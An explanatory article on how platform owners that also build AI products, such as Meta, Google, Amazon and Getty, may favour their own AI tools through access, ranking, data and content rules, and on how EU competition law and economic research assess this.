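# Self-preferencing by AI developers that also run content platforms

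## What is self-preferencing, and what changes when the platform owner also makes AI?

In October 2025 Meta, which owns the messaging service WhatsApp, changed its terms for businesses to bar other companies from offering general-purpose AI assistants there. Only Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained. In June 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition rules, ordered Meta to readmit the others while it investigates (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

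Lawyers call it self-preferencing when a platform treats its own product better than rival products that depend on the platform. The platform owner is the company that sets and enforces the rules of a marketplace, app store, video site, messaging service or operating system. Problems arise when the owner also competes on the platform. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) uses the example of Amazon, which sells its own goods on the marketplace it runs. Its interests as host and as seller sometimes conflict. A company has a dual role in AI when it sets a platform's rules and also sells AI tools that compete with the tools those rules govern.

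Self-preferencing is when a company favours its own products, as a supermarket does when it puts its own-brand cereal at eye level. The practice is common. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), which cover the EU's ban on abuse of a dominant position, no general rule makes self-preferencing a problem, even when a dominant company does it, but it can distort competition in some situations. Whether a given instance is unlawful therefore depends on several other considerations.

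### Dominance, leveraging and foreclosure

The EU ban applies only to dominant companies, meaning those with enough market power to act largely without regard to rivals and customers. The nearest term in US law is monopoly power. The European Commission treats a market share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance by itself, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Below 40%, it considers dominance generally unlikely. It gives shares less weight in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, because a big share there may not last.

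These cases usually depend on whether the company is dominant in the platform's market, not in AI assistants, where dominance would probably be very hard to prove. Messaging, for example, is a much more settled market than AI, and in the WhatsApp case the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had been dominant in consumer communication apps since at least January 2023.

Leveraging, the use of power in one market to gain in another, links the two markets. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera (2026), said it seemed that Meta expected to use WhatsApp's reach to help its own assistant and shut out rivals. An owner can also use leveraging defensively, to protect the platform itself. An assistant that compares prices and books tickets does some of what people now use a search engine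 or an app store for. The search engine's owner therefore has a reason to restrict that assistant, even if its own assistant never makes money.

Foreclosure is conduct that shuts rivals out of a market or makes it much harder for them to compete there. It can happen without a rival going bankrupt, since the European Commission also counts higher barriers to entry and limits on a rival's growth. The Commission has to show that the conduct is capable of causing harm and that the risk is more than hypothetical, but not that the harm has already happened. The economist Massimo Motta showed in 2023, in work cited in the economic model *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), that self-preferencing can foreclose rivals even when a company calls it product design.

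Refusal to deal, which EU lawyers call refusal to supply, is a related idea in which a company will not supply a rival or let it use a facility. Self-preferencing is broader, since a rival may be on the platform and still be worse off there. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight*, describes the WhatsApp case as a self-preferencing concern, while the Commission provisionally found that Meta refused access to infrastructure it had built for outsiders and previously kept open to them. The label matters because EU courts generally require more proof to condemn a plain refusal.

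### Judging afterwards and setting duties in advance

Competition law works after the fact. Once a company has acted and a rival has complained, an authority or court works out what happened and whether it did harm. EU lawmakers gave the slowness of this process as one reason for writing a separate platform statute. In the text from the Council of the European Union, they observe that ordinary enforcement "requires an extensive investigation of often very complex facts".

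The slow method lets the company justify its conduct. In the EU it may offer an objective justification by showing that the conduct was necessary and proportionate for a legitimate aim such as safety. In the US it may offer a procompetitive justification, which is a benefit to competition or consumers given as the reason for a restriction. An authority can answer that a less restrictive alternative existed, meaning a rule that would protect users about as well while excluding fewer rivals. It can also answer that the stated reason is a pretext, for example that safety is not the real or sufficient reason for the rule. Meta has already tried a defence of this general kind. *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, from the legal news service MLex, reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion.

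An authority that fears acting too late can impose interim measures, which are temporary orders issued before it finishes an investigation. The WhatsApp order is one. Ribera defended it by arguing that the market might otherwise tip towards one company before the case ended.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets fixed duties in advance for large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, so nobody has to prove harm in each case. This is faster but less flexible. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) points out that, under the DMA's duty to rank products fairly, a gatekeeper cannot argue that the benefits of favouring itself outweigh the harm. The DMA's list of duties also has gaps. Macfarlanes thinks the Commission probably opened its AI cases against Meta and Google under ordinary competition law because some of the conduct did not fit the list. One of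 the DMA's fair-access duties, for instance, covers app stores, social networks and search engines but not video sites such as YouTube.

### Five ways a rule can favour the owner's AI

Most of the rules in dispute look like ordinary housekeeping. They favour the owner's AI through one or more of five channels.

- The owner decides who gets access to the platform and its functions. Meta's WhatsApp ban is the plain case. A subtler one is a phone on which only the maker's assistant answers to a spoken wake word. There the missing thing is interoperability, the ability of a rival's product to use the same functions of a system as the owner's product.
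- It decides what content people may post. A video site could remove clips from outside AI generators as synthetic spam and leave up similar clips from its own.
- It decides how to rank or label things. Google promoted its own comparison-shopping service in its search results at rivals' expense, and in 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision against it.
- It decides who may use the platform's data. In December 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Google had trained AI models on YouTube videos while barring rival developers from doing so.
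- It decides which tools count as safe. An app store could demand that every AI agent pass a security review which the store owner, itself a seller of agents, designs and runs.

The channels overlap, since a tool that fails the safety review usually also loses access. None of them requires the owner to charge anyone a higher price. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, the legal companion to the economic model of the same name, Besanson and Celani (2026) expect exclusion in AI markets to come often through unequal service and the steering of users, not only through posted prices. They write about companies that run AI models for other developers, but the point also applies to platform owners. Slower approvals and less prominent buttons are harder to compare than prices.

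### Why AI sharpens an old problem

A platform that restricts rival AI products can often plausibly claim to be protecting people, and sometimes the claim is true. A shopping site that buries a rival's toasters cannot plausibly say the same. An AI assistant with access to a person's messages can leak them, a malicious web page can trick a shopping agent into paying the wrong party, and image generators can produce convincing fakes of real people. A platform would be worse without rules on such things. The European Commission accepts that protecting product safety or the security of a company's own services can justify conduct that would otherwise be an abuse.

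The platform owner also knows much more about these risks than rivals and regulators do, because it sees the attempted attacks and the complaints, and it has the code. The Commission puts the burden of proving a justification on the dominant company, partly because that company is well placed to produce the evidence. This helps, but the owner still chooses which evidence to collect.

The company that writes the test also has a conflict of interest, because it gains when a rival fails. This can do damage even if the company acts in good faith, because engineers who have spent two years building an assistant will tend to regard its design as the safe one and see a risk wherever a competitor did things differently.

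Football has had the same problem, because its governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, run competitions and also decide whether other organisers may hold them. Drawing on the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on the matter, the European Commission says that a dominant company with both roles may harm competition by the very nature of its rules if they let it turn rivals away at its discretion, without criteria that are "transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory". The Commission's wording applies beyond sport, and it is a fairly good fit for a platform owner that approves rival AI tools.

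Besanson and Celani describe an "open early / closed late" pattern that enforcement officials have warned about. A company offers generous access while it wants others to build on its system, then tightens the terms or lets the service degrade once they would find it costly to leave. This timing makes matters worse because a safety reason is easy to find at the second stage, when the system has users and some of them have come to harm.

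### Three kinds of unequal rule

People who argue about these rules often talk past each other, because "unequal" can mean quite different things.

A rule may single out rivals in its own text, and Meta's WhatsApp terms come close to this. They barred businesses whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant from using WhatsApp's business connection, while a travel agent could still use AI there to answer its customers. The terms did not have to name a competitor, because Meta AI is built into the app and does not need the business connection, so the ban could affect only outsiders. There is little doubt about whom such a rule affects, so people soon turn to arguing about the reason for it.

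A neutral rule may burden rivals more than the platform owner. For example, a phone maker might require every AI app to run its model on the phone itself, so that private data never leaves the device. The same rule applies to everyone and may be a good one. But the phone maker designed the chip and had its own model ready a year ago, while a start-up that runs its model in a data centre can't offer its app on that phone. This unequal effect proves little, because any real safety standard excludes somebody. Judging the rule requires knowing how much protection it provides and whether a less restrictive one would provide about as much.

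A platform owner may also enforce a neutral rule selectively. For example, a video site might ban deceptive synthetic video from any source, but remove clips from outside generators within hours and clips from its own generator the following week, if at all. Reading the rule would not expose this, because the evidence is in enforcement records, which the platform owner holds. Outsiders can try to measure the difference, but *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* describes accurate identification of self-preferencing as a challenge on platforms in general, and AI safety decisions add a further complication.

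### Which companies hold the dual role

The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists seven companies as gatekeepers, with 23 designated services between them. All of the companies except the travel site Booking.com are also substantial makers of AI tools.

| Company | Designated platforms | Some of its own AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Google Search, YouTube, Google Play, Android, Chrome, Google Maps, Google Shopping, online advertising | Gemini; AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search |
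| Amazon | Amazon Marketplace, Amazon Advertising | Alexa; the shopping assistant Rufus |
| Apple | App Store, iOS, iPadOS, Safari | Siri; Apple Intelligence |
| ByteDance | TikTok | Doubao; AI video tools in CapCut |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger, Meta Ads | Meta AI |
| Microsoft | Windows, LinkedIn | Copilot |

Designation depends on a platform's size and on whether it is an important gateway between businesses and their users, so a competition case against any company on this list would still have to establish dominance separately. The list also leaves out some platforms whose owners make AI. For example, the social network X and the AI assistant Grok share an owner, but X is not designated. Cloud computing, on which many AI developers depend, is not on the list either, though the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*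 (2026) records investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. These opened in November 2025 and were still running when the report appeared in May 2026.

A company can set the rules on one platform and be an excluded rival on another. Microsoft sets the terms for Windows, yet the Italian competition authority named its Copilot among the assistants affected by the WhatsApp ban, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. Meta has stressed the size of such rivals, complaining in a statement quoted by Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. Meta is right about some of the beneficiaries, but the assistants that Ribera named as users of WhatsApp before the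 ban also included much smaller ones, such as Luzia and Poke.

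## When does it pay a platform to shut out rival AI tools, and who is harmed?

A platform owner gives something up when it bars rival AI tools, because people come to a platform partly for what other companies offer on it. If sellers on a marketplace have good software for writing their listings, the marketplace attracts more goods and buyers, and its owner collects more commission. Chicago School economists, who made American antitrust thinking more tolerant of such conduct from the late 1970s, developed this observation into the single-monopoly-profit argument. When customers use two products together, they will pay only so much for the pair. A company with a monopoly over one product can already collect the whole monopoly profit through that product's price, so it gains nothing by driving rivals out of the market for the other. It does better if it lets the best supplier win and charges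 for access.

Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, call the platform version of this argument "internalizing complementary efficiencies". On this view, even a monopolist closes its platform only when openness is inefficient. They think the argument is often persuasive but list eight situations in which it fails.

The economist Federico Etro has worked out when it holds exactly. Etro (2023), *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, starts from a setting in which several companies make the same product and compete until none earns a profit, while the marketplace takes a percentage of each sale. The most profitable commission is one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose an AI listing tool costs €15 a month to supply and the elasticity is 4. The commission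 is then 25%, the tool sells for €20, and the marketplace keeps €5. If the marketplace sold its own tool instead, with the same €15 supply cost, its best price would also be €20 and its profit also €5, so it has no reason to prefer its own. If the outside companies could supply the tool for €12, they would sell it at €16. The marketplace would keep only €4 a sale but would have about 2.4 times as many sales, so it would earn nearly twice as much as from its own tool.

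### A worked example

In this example, also invented, a marketplace has 1,000,000 sellers, of whom 700,000 use AI tools made by other companies. The owner bans those tools, and half of the 700,000 move to the owner's tool at €5 a month each. This brings in €1.75 million a month, assuming the tool costs nothing to run. If 2% of all sellers leave in annoyance, and each was worth €20 a month, the owner loses €400,000 a month and is still €1.35 million a month ahead. The owner breaks even if 8.75% of sellers leave, because 87,500 sellers at €20 each come to €1.75 million.

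Suppose the rival tools also make it easy to post fake listings, and the resulting fraud costs the platform €2 million a month. With 2% still leaving, the same ban earns the platform €1.6 million a month even if nobody adopts the owner's tool.

| Share of sellers who leave | Monthly result if the ban only helps the owner's tool | Monthly result if the ban only stops fraud | Monthly result if it does both |
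|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +€1.35 million | +€1.60 million | +€3.35 million |
| 8.75% | €0 | +€0.25 million | +€2.00 million |
| 12% | −€0.65 million | −€0.40 million | +€1.35 million |

Proof that the ban was profitable is therefore little evidence of why the owner imposed it, because the ban would have been profitable whether the owner wanted to crush its rivals or stop fraud. An owner may well have both motives, and its own managers may not know which one led to the ban.

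The example also shows that the single-monopoly-profit argument is partly right, because the owner could charge the makers of rival tools for access instead of banning the tools. A fee of about €1.93 a month for each of the 700,000 sellers would bring in the same €1.35 million as the ban, and if the tool makers absorbed the fee, no seller would have a reason to leave. An owner that can charge more than this should prefer the fee. So a ban without a safety reason suggests that the owner either cannot collect such a fee or wants something other than short-term profit.

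### When exclusion pays anyway

Sometimes a law or regulator caps the price an owner can charge for access. Farrell and Weiser list this exception as Baxter's Law, after William Baxter, the US official who settled the case that broke up AT&T. A company that cannot charge the full monopoly price in its regulated market has a reason to take over a neighbouring market without a price cap and collect the profit there. A milder version of this problem can arise without a regulator, because platforms often set one commission for a whole category of products. Etro explains that this uniform rate will be too low for some of them, which gives the owner an excessive incentive to promote its own versions.

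The way a platform makes money often limits its incentive to shut out rival AI tools. A marketplace that lives on commissions loses revenue each time it hides an outside seller. A free messaging service or search engine that lives on advertising may have no such revenue to lose, and it gains when people stay inside its own services. Etro points out that the antitrust debate over self-preferencing began with advertising-funded platforms for this reason. Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp are closer to this model than Amazon's marketplace is, so the reassuring results about marketplaces may not apply to them. An owner can start charging rivals, as with Meta's fee for rival assistants on WhatsApp (covered in a later section), but a high enough fee excludes them as effectively as a ban.

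An owner may also exclude a rival to protect the platform itself, as a search engine's owner might do with a shopping assistant. *The Complementor's Dilemma* describes how challengers usually begin as complementors, companies whose products work with a platform and draw on its users. The more they succeed, the more the owner sees them as a threat. *Friends or foes?* gives the example of Meerkat, an app that let people broadcast live video to their Twitter followers. Twitter bought a competing app, Periscope, and cut off Meerkat's access to Twitter's data on who follows whom, after which Meerkat disappeared.

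Suppose that the rival AI tools in the invented marketplace can also list a seller's goods on other sites, or that buyers might start to shop directly through the tools. The owner could then lose the whole €20 million a month that it earns from its million sellers. If allowing the tools carries a 10% risk of that loss, removing the risk is worth an average of €2 million a month, which is more than the owner's own tool earns. An owner that fears being replaced has the most reason to exclude the tools that users would value most.

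A ban that loses money at first can also be profitable later if it weakens rivals. An AI tool is expensive to develop and may improve as more people use it and correct it, so the company with the most users in the early years may end up with the best product. In the bottom row of the table, 12% of sellers leave, and a ban without any fraud saving loses the owner €650,000 a month, or €15.6 million over two years. If its rivals have by then fallen too far behind to return, the owner can raise its price from €5 to €8. If nobody leaves because of the increase, it then earns €400,000 a month more than it would have without the ban, and recovers its losses in a little over three years.

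This is the tipping that Ribera feared in the WhatsApp case. It is also the hardest of these motives to establish, since doing so requires forecasting a fast-changing industry. A ban on one platform may not keep a rival small, because AI companies also reach people through their own apps and websites. Such a ban matters much more where users cannot easily find the tool elsewhere, or where the useful data exist only on the platform.

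Finally, the argument assumes that users compare what is on offer, and many don't. Etro sets out a model by Hervas-Drane and Shelegia in which a share λ of buyers simply take the product that the platform recommends, while the others look for the cheapest. The owner recommends its own product to the first group at the highest price they will pay, a, and collects a commission at rate τ on the outside seller's sales to the second. If both products cost c to supply, the outside seller charges

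p = (λa + (1 − λ)c) / (1 − τ(1 − λ)),

which is just low enough that the owner would rather not undercut it. Suppose that buyers will pay up to €30, the product costs €10 and the commission is 15%. When 20% of buyers follow the recommendation, they pay €30 and the careful buyers pay about €15.90. When 40% follow it, the careful buyers pay about €19.80. Biased recommendations can thus raise prices even for people who ignore them, because the owner has less reason to compete for the careful buyers. The outside seller, oddly, benefits. An AI assistant that gives one answer instead of a page of results could plausibly increase the share of people who take what the platform recommends.

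### Do users lose when the owner competes?

Economists disagree about whether users would gain if platform owners stopped selling their own products. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, model a platform that hosts other sellers, copies their products and favours its own. They find that banning the owner from selling (a form of structural separation, discussed in the section on remedies) can leave consumers worse off even on such a platform, because the owner's product limits what the other sellers can charge. In the situations they regard as most realistic, stopping the copying and favouritism gives better results than banning the owner from selling.

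Anderson and Bedre-Defolie's *Hybrid Platform Model* reaches the opposite conclusion, that banning a platform owner from selling its own products helps consumers. In the model, an owner with a better product of its own raises the fee it charges other sellers, and consumers end up worse off. Much of the disagreement is about whether the outside sellers stay. If they do, the owner's product keeps their prices down, but if higher fees drive them away, consumers lose choice.

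A ban on favouritism alone is also risky. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms*, argue that a platform owner may use self-preferencing to keep too many sellers from crowding the marketplace. If the law bans the practice, the owner may raise commissions instead and deter more sellers than before, which hurts consumers. In other cases, the ban attracts more sellers and consumers gain. Li, Li and Luo (2026), in *Hybrid Platform Competition*, find that competing platforms add their own products mainly to attract buyers, not to displace sellers.

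The results of these models differ too much to give either side in the policy debate all the support it would like. The models mostly cover an owner that sells alongside its rivals. A platform that removes its rivals altogether gives up the main benefit that Hagiu and colleagues identify, because the owner's AI tool and rRivals' tools can put pressure on each other's prices only while both are available on the platform.

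### What the Amazon studies measured

Economists have measured self-preferencing by studying Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recruited 184 American shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them, which produced data on 3,019 searches and 228,281 results. In searches where at least one Amazon brand appeared, those brands had an average position of 33, against 43 for other products. Some of this gap is easy to justify, since the Amazon products were cheaper and had more reviews. After the researchers adjusted for price, ratings, delivery and relevance to the search, Amazon's brands still ranked about four places higher than similar products. Paid placement raised a product by about six and a half places. Across the researchers' checks, the boost from carrying an Amazon brand was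 30% to 60% as large as the boost from paid placement.

Unlike Amazon, they could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product. If shoppers buy Amazon's batteries more often than their price and ratings would predict, a neutral ranking would also place them higher.

*Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (Waldfogel, 2024) avoids the problem by looking for a sudden change in rankings. It uses over 8 million listings from 100 common searches, run every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites between June 2023 and March 2024. Until October 2023, Amazon's products ranked about 30 places higher than others with similar prices and ratings. That month the advantage fell to about 20 places, while the rankings of other well-known brands hardly changed. About a quarter of the change came from the same products ranking lower. The rest came from Amazon products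 that were still on sale but no longer appeared in the first three pages of results.

Amazon's products are unlikely to have become less appealing all over the world within a few weeks, so Amazon almost certainly changed how it ranked them. The EU had named Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company the same month. The timing suggests that legal pressure prompted the change, but the products' ranking advantage fell in the EU, the US and elsewhere, so the study cannot show which authority was responsible or whether shoppers benefited. Waldfogel does not treat the original 30-place advantage as favouritism. Farronato and colleagues found a much smaller gap using different searches and more detailed controls, which shows how much such estimates depend on method.

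### Where favouring the owner's product helps

The usual defence of integration is that it lowers prices. ITIF's *No, Digital Platforms Competing With Third-Party Services Is Not Anticompetitive* (2026), from a Washington think tank, compares Amazon's brands to the radios that car makers install in their own cars. When one company makes both parts, customers pay one profit margin instead of two. If a single outside company makes the invented €15 listing tool and has no close competitor, it adds its own margin on top of the platform's 25% commission, and the price comes to €26.67. An owner that could supply the same tool at the same cost would charge €20 and earn more than twice as much from it, so the platform and its users would both gain. This justifies offering the owner's tool, but banning the rival's needs a further argument.

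There is some evidence that prices fall after a platform owner enters. Etro reviews a study by Crawford and colleagues, who used Amazon's own sales records for home and kitchen goods in Germany from 2016 to 2021. When Amazon began to sell a product that others already sold, the other sellers' prices fell slightly, and their sales and revenues changed little. Etro concludes that Amazon enters mainly to widen the range of products and strengthen competition. Etro's survey mostly favours Amazon, although it also covers models that do not, and Etro disclosed consulting work for the company in another paper.

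The best evidence that users value an owner's products comes from an experiment. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) gave 1,579 Amazon shoppers a set of shopping tasks. A browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one group and an equal number of randomly chosen products from a second, while a third saw the normal site. Shoppers who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews. They did not search harder or go to other shops.

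Some shoppers prefer Amazon's brands. Using a model of demand based on shoppers' choices, the researchers estimated that removing those brands would cut consumers' benefit by 5.4%, or 17 cents a search. Higher prices from other sellers accounted for only about a tenth of the loss. The researchers also simulated moving Amazon's brands down the results to where their characteristics would place them. This left consumers slightly worse off, because those who like the brands had a harder time finding them.

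The result counts against the view that ending self-preferencing always helps users. But it covers only a short period and people who shop on a computer, and the researchers left out the entry of new products. (Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the three had completed the work.) The result also doesn't support an owner's case for banning rival AI tools. Shoppers were worse off because they lost products that some of them preferred, and a ban would likewise take away tools that some sellers prefer. In the invented marketplace, half of the 700,000 sellers end up with a tool they had passed over when they had a choice, and the rest do without or leave.

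Quality control is the most important defence for AI, and it has some theoretical support. In the model in *Gatekeepers and Self Preferencing* (Decarolis and Li, 2026), sellers choose the services that support a sale, but those services also affect buyers. A seller might pick a cheap AI tool that exaggerates what the goods can do, which would harm buyers. A platform owner that hears from both sides has a reason to set standards. The paper also studies a French intervention in Google's display-advertising business and reports that it had unintended consequences. But the Amazon studies measured rankings, prices and choices, not fraud or safety, so we cannot tell from them how much protection a restriction on AI tools provides.

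### What happens to rivals' innovation

An eight-week experiment would miss the harm from products that developers never build. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied developers of apps for Android, Google's phone operating system. When the threat of Google's entry into a market grew, the affected developers raised the prices of their apps there and shifted their innovation to other areas. The harm to users depends on where that effort goes. A summary of the research, published under the same title, suggests that developers may have ended up in less profitable areas but may also have stopped duplicating one another's work.

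A platform owner's entry into a market can also encourage rivals. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016) examines Google's release of its Photos app and suggests that rival developers may have to improve their apps to keep up, and that a big new product may draw attention to the whole category. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) compares Apple's and Google's app stores. It finds that Apple's own apps had positive effects on outside developers and encouraged innovation, but does not find the same on Android.

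Both of the hopeful mechanisms work only if rivals can still reach users. A developer can respond to a better-funded competitor by trying to build a better app. But a developer who expects the platform owner to withdraw access has a reason not to start, or to build something the owner will never want to sell. For AI tools, this discouraged development may be the largest harm from exclusion, and it can begin before any ban, as soon as developers and their investors think one is likely.

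## Which content rules treat a platform's own AI differently from other people's?

Developers who fear exclusion can start by reading a platform's content rules, which set out what people may post and sometimes who may train AI on those posts. Some rules openly treat the owner's AI differently, while others have the same wording for everyone but leave room for selective enforcement.

| Rule | Evidence of unequal treatment | Competition authorities |
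|---|---|---|
| Audible's ACX marketplace requires human narrators, while Audible sells Amazon's AI narration | Documented in the rule and in Amazon's own programmes | No known case |
| Getty Images and Shutterstock refused contributors' AI images and sold their own image generators | Documented, with a fairly strong copyright reason at Getty | No known case |
| YouTube labels realistic AI video | Documented, but now stricter for Google's own tools | No known case |
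| YouTube withholds pay from mass-produced AI video | Suspicion only | No known case |
| Google may train AI on YouTube uploads, and rivals need each creator's permission | Documented in YouTube's terms | European Commission investigating |
| Google's AI answers use publishers' articles | Documented lack of choice until June 2026, disputed since | European Commission investigating; orders in the UK and Turkey |

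A documented difference in treatment may still be lawful, and several of these companies may not be dominant. Dominance is best established for Google in general search, where the European Commission has found it dominant more than once and a US court ruled in 2024 that it held an illegal monopoly. No authority appears to have made a similar finding about Audible or the image libraries, and YouTube's dominance is less settled than Google Search's.

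### Human narrators for audiobooks

Amazon owns the audiobook seller Audible, which runs ACX, a marketplace where authors and publishers hire narrators and submit finished recordings. In December 2020 ACX refused all computer-read books, explaining that Audible's listeners "choose audiobooks for the performance of the material, as well as the story". The ACX rules of May 2021 still listed no exceptions.

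Under the current ACX requirements, a submitted audiobook "must be narrated by a human unless otherwise authorized". Narration Box, a company that sells AI narration, dates this version to 15 April 2026. ACX also tells authors and publishers not to pay a producer if they suspect unauthorised use of synthetic speech.

The AI narration that Audible sells comes through Amazon's own programmes, according to Narration Box. One is Virtual Voice, an invitation-only service in which Amazon generates recordings for authors who self-publish through Kindle Direct Publishing. These titles carry the label "Narrator: Virtual Voice". Another, Voice Replica, lets ACX narrators offer an AI copy of their voice. In May 2025 Audible also announced AI narration for selected publishers, with a choice of more than 100 synthetic voices.

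Amazon probably didn't write its ban on synthetic speech to protect Virtual Voice, which appeared in late 2023. The ban was in force about three years earlier, when computer voices were a good deal worse. But the reason Amazon gave in 2020 doesn't explain why it now treats its own synthetic voice differently from other people's. A listener who wants a human performance will be as disappointed by Amazon's synthetic voice as by anyone else's.

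Amazon could offer two better reasons. It knows where its own voices came from, whereas an outside recording might imitate an actor who never agreed to it. One person with the right software could also submit hundreds of poor recordings in a week. Neither problem appears in the current ACX requirements, and Audible could address both less restrictively by asking for proof of consent to the voice, limiting uploads and putting its existing label on outside recordings.

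The rule mostly hurts companies that sell narration software. Suppose an author expects an AI-narrated book to earn €1,000, of which €600 would come from Audible. A recording made with a rival's tool can earn only the other €400. If that recording costs €500, the author won't buy it, even though it would be profitable if it could be sold on Audible.

How often this happens depends on Audible's share of sales. Narration Box lists Spotify, Google Play Books and Kobo among the other outlets that accept AI narration. The company has an interest in telling customers so, but these alternatives are still evidence against Audible's dominance. The inequality may also be temporary, because ACX says Audible is working to accept outside synthetic narration, though it has given no date. Even if Audible accepts such recordings, it could give them lower royalties or less prominence than Amazon's.

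### Stock images and the copyright defence

Stock libraries license photographers' and illustrators' pictures to advertisers, publishers and other customers. Getty Images stopped accepting AI-generated pictures in September 2022. Its chief executive, Craig Peters, cited unsettled questions about copyright in the pictures and the rights of people whose work or likeness had gone into them. A year later Getty began selling its own image generator, built with the chipmaker Nvidia.

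Getty's reason is fairly strong. Its customers pay partly for the assurance that nobody will sue them for using a picture. Getty trained its generator on its own licensed library, so it could offer legal protection for the results, but it couldn't know what had gone into a picture that a contributor made with another company's tool. In early 2023 it sued Stability AI, the maker of one such tool, for copying its photographs. That was an expensive step, which suggests that Getty took the copyright problem seriously. Getty also said that it would not add the pictures its customers generated to the library for others to license, so the library excluded its own AI pictures as well as other people's.

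Shutterstock's position was weaker. In October 2022 it announced that it would sell pictures made with OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, but would not accept AI pictures from contributors. It argued that nobody could attribute such a picture to an individual author with clear rights to license it. It also set up a fund to pay contributors whose work had helped train the AI, which addressed a fair complaint about pay. But the authorship problem applied equally to the DALL-E pictures Shutterstock was selling, and OpenAI had not trained DALL-E 2 on Shutterstock's library alone.

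Adobe has the same dual role as Getty but found a less restrictive rule workable. In December 2022 it published rules under which its library, Adobe Stock, accepted AI pictures from any company's generator if contributors labelled them and had the necessary rights. It kept accepting pictures from other tools after introducing its own generator, Firefly, a few months later. However, the rule relies on contributors to be truthful about their rights, and they may not know what a generator's maker trained it on. Adobe's labels may therefore not give customers the level of assurance that Getty offers.

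None of the three stock libraries looks dominant in image generation, where customers can go straight to OpenAI, Google or Midjourney. They have also competed with one another in stock pictures, although Getty and Shutterstock agreed in January 2025 to merge. A contributor whom Getty or Shutterstock rejected could still sell through Adobe.

### YouTube's labels for AI video

YouTube, which Google owns, announced in March 2024 that creators would have to tell viewers when they used AI to make realistic video. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* (2024) explained that viewers increasingly wanted to know. The current rule, in YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, applies when creators use AI to "meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content". A creator has to disclose a fake tornado approaching a real city, but not a unicorn in a fantasy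 world or an AI-written script.

Google makes some of the AI tools that YouTube creators use, including the video generator Veo and Dream Screen, which creates backgrounds for YouTube's short videos. Under an earlier version of YouTube's rule, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, these built-in tools disclosed the use of AI automatically, while anyone who used another company's tool had to disclose it by hand during the upload. That saved users of Google's tools a step and spared them the risk of penalties, since YouTube can remove videos or stop paying creators who repeatedly fail to disclose. The advantage was small and had an innocent explanation, because YouTube knows when its own tool made a clip but often can't tell when another company's did.

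Since May 2026, YouTube's labeling rules have mostly been stricter for video made with its own AI tools than for video made with other companies' tools. YouTube explains in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that it now detects some realistic AI video automatically and puts the label in a more visible place, directly below the player or, for short videos, on the video itself. Creators can usually remove a label they consider mistaken, but not if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or if the file contains C2PA metadata (a standard record of how a file was made) showing that AI generated all of it.

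If labels put viewers off, the rule gives creators a reason to avoid Google's tools. It also burdens careful rivals more than careless ones, because videos from a generator that adds a C2PA record get a permanent label, while users of a generator that adds no record can dispute theirs. This seems to be a side effect of relying on the best evidence available, and it is hard to see how it helps Google. YouTube says a label alone does not affect a video's recommendations or its eligibility to earn money, but outsiders can't easily check the claim about recommendations.

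### Who gets paid for AI video

Creators in the YouTube Partner Program receive a share of advertising and subscription revenue. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule the "inauthentic content" rule and said that it had always refused to pay for such material. Its examples included AI videos made from generic templates without the creator's "original, authentic insights or perspective". Creators can also lose pay without using AI, for example by reading out other people's articles or posting slideshows with no commentary.

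A revision to YouTube's monetization rules that took effect on 16 July 2026 sets out three categories of video that do not qualify, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026): repetitive or template-based videos, emotionally manipulative ones such as staged animal rescues, and AI personas that discuss sensitive subjects such as health, money or law. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said that AI can help people make good videos but also enables "content farming", and that viewers find manipulative videos off-putting. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) also links the change to YouTube's competition with television for advertisers, who worry about what appears next to their advertisements.

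None of this depends on which company's AI made the video, but YouTube has a motive to be lenient with its own tools. In eWeek's *YouTube CEO Says Cutting ‘AI Slop’ Is a 2026 Priority* (2026), chief executive Neal Mohan promises both a crackdown on low-quality AI video and more AI tools for creators. More than a million channels a day were already using YouTube's AI tools in December 2025. One planned tool would let creators make short videos with an AI version of themselves. A creator who used it to give investment advice might well fall into the third category, and YouTube would then have to decide whether to withhold pay for a use of its own product.

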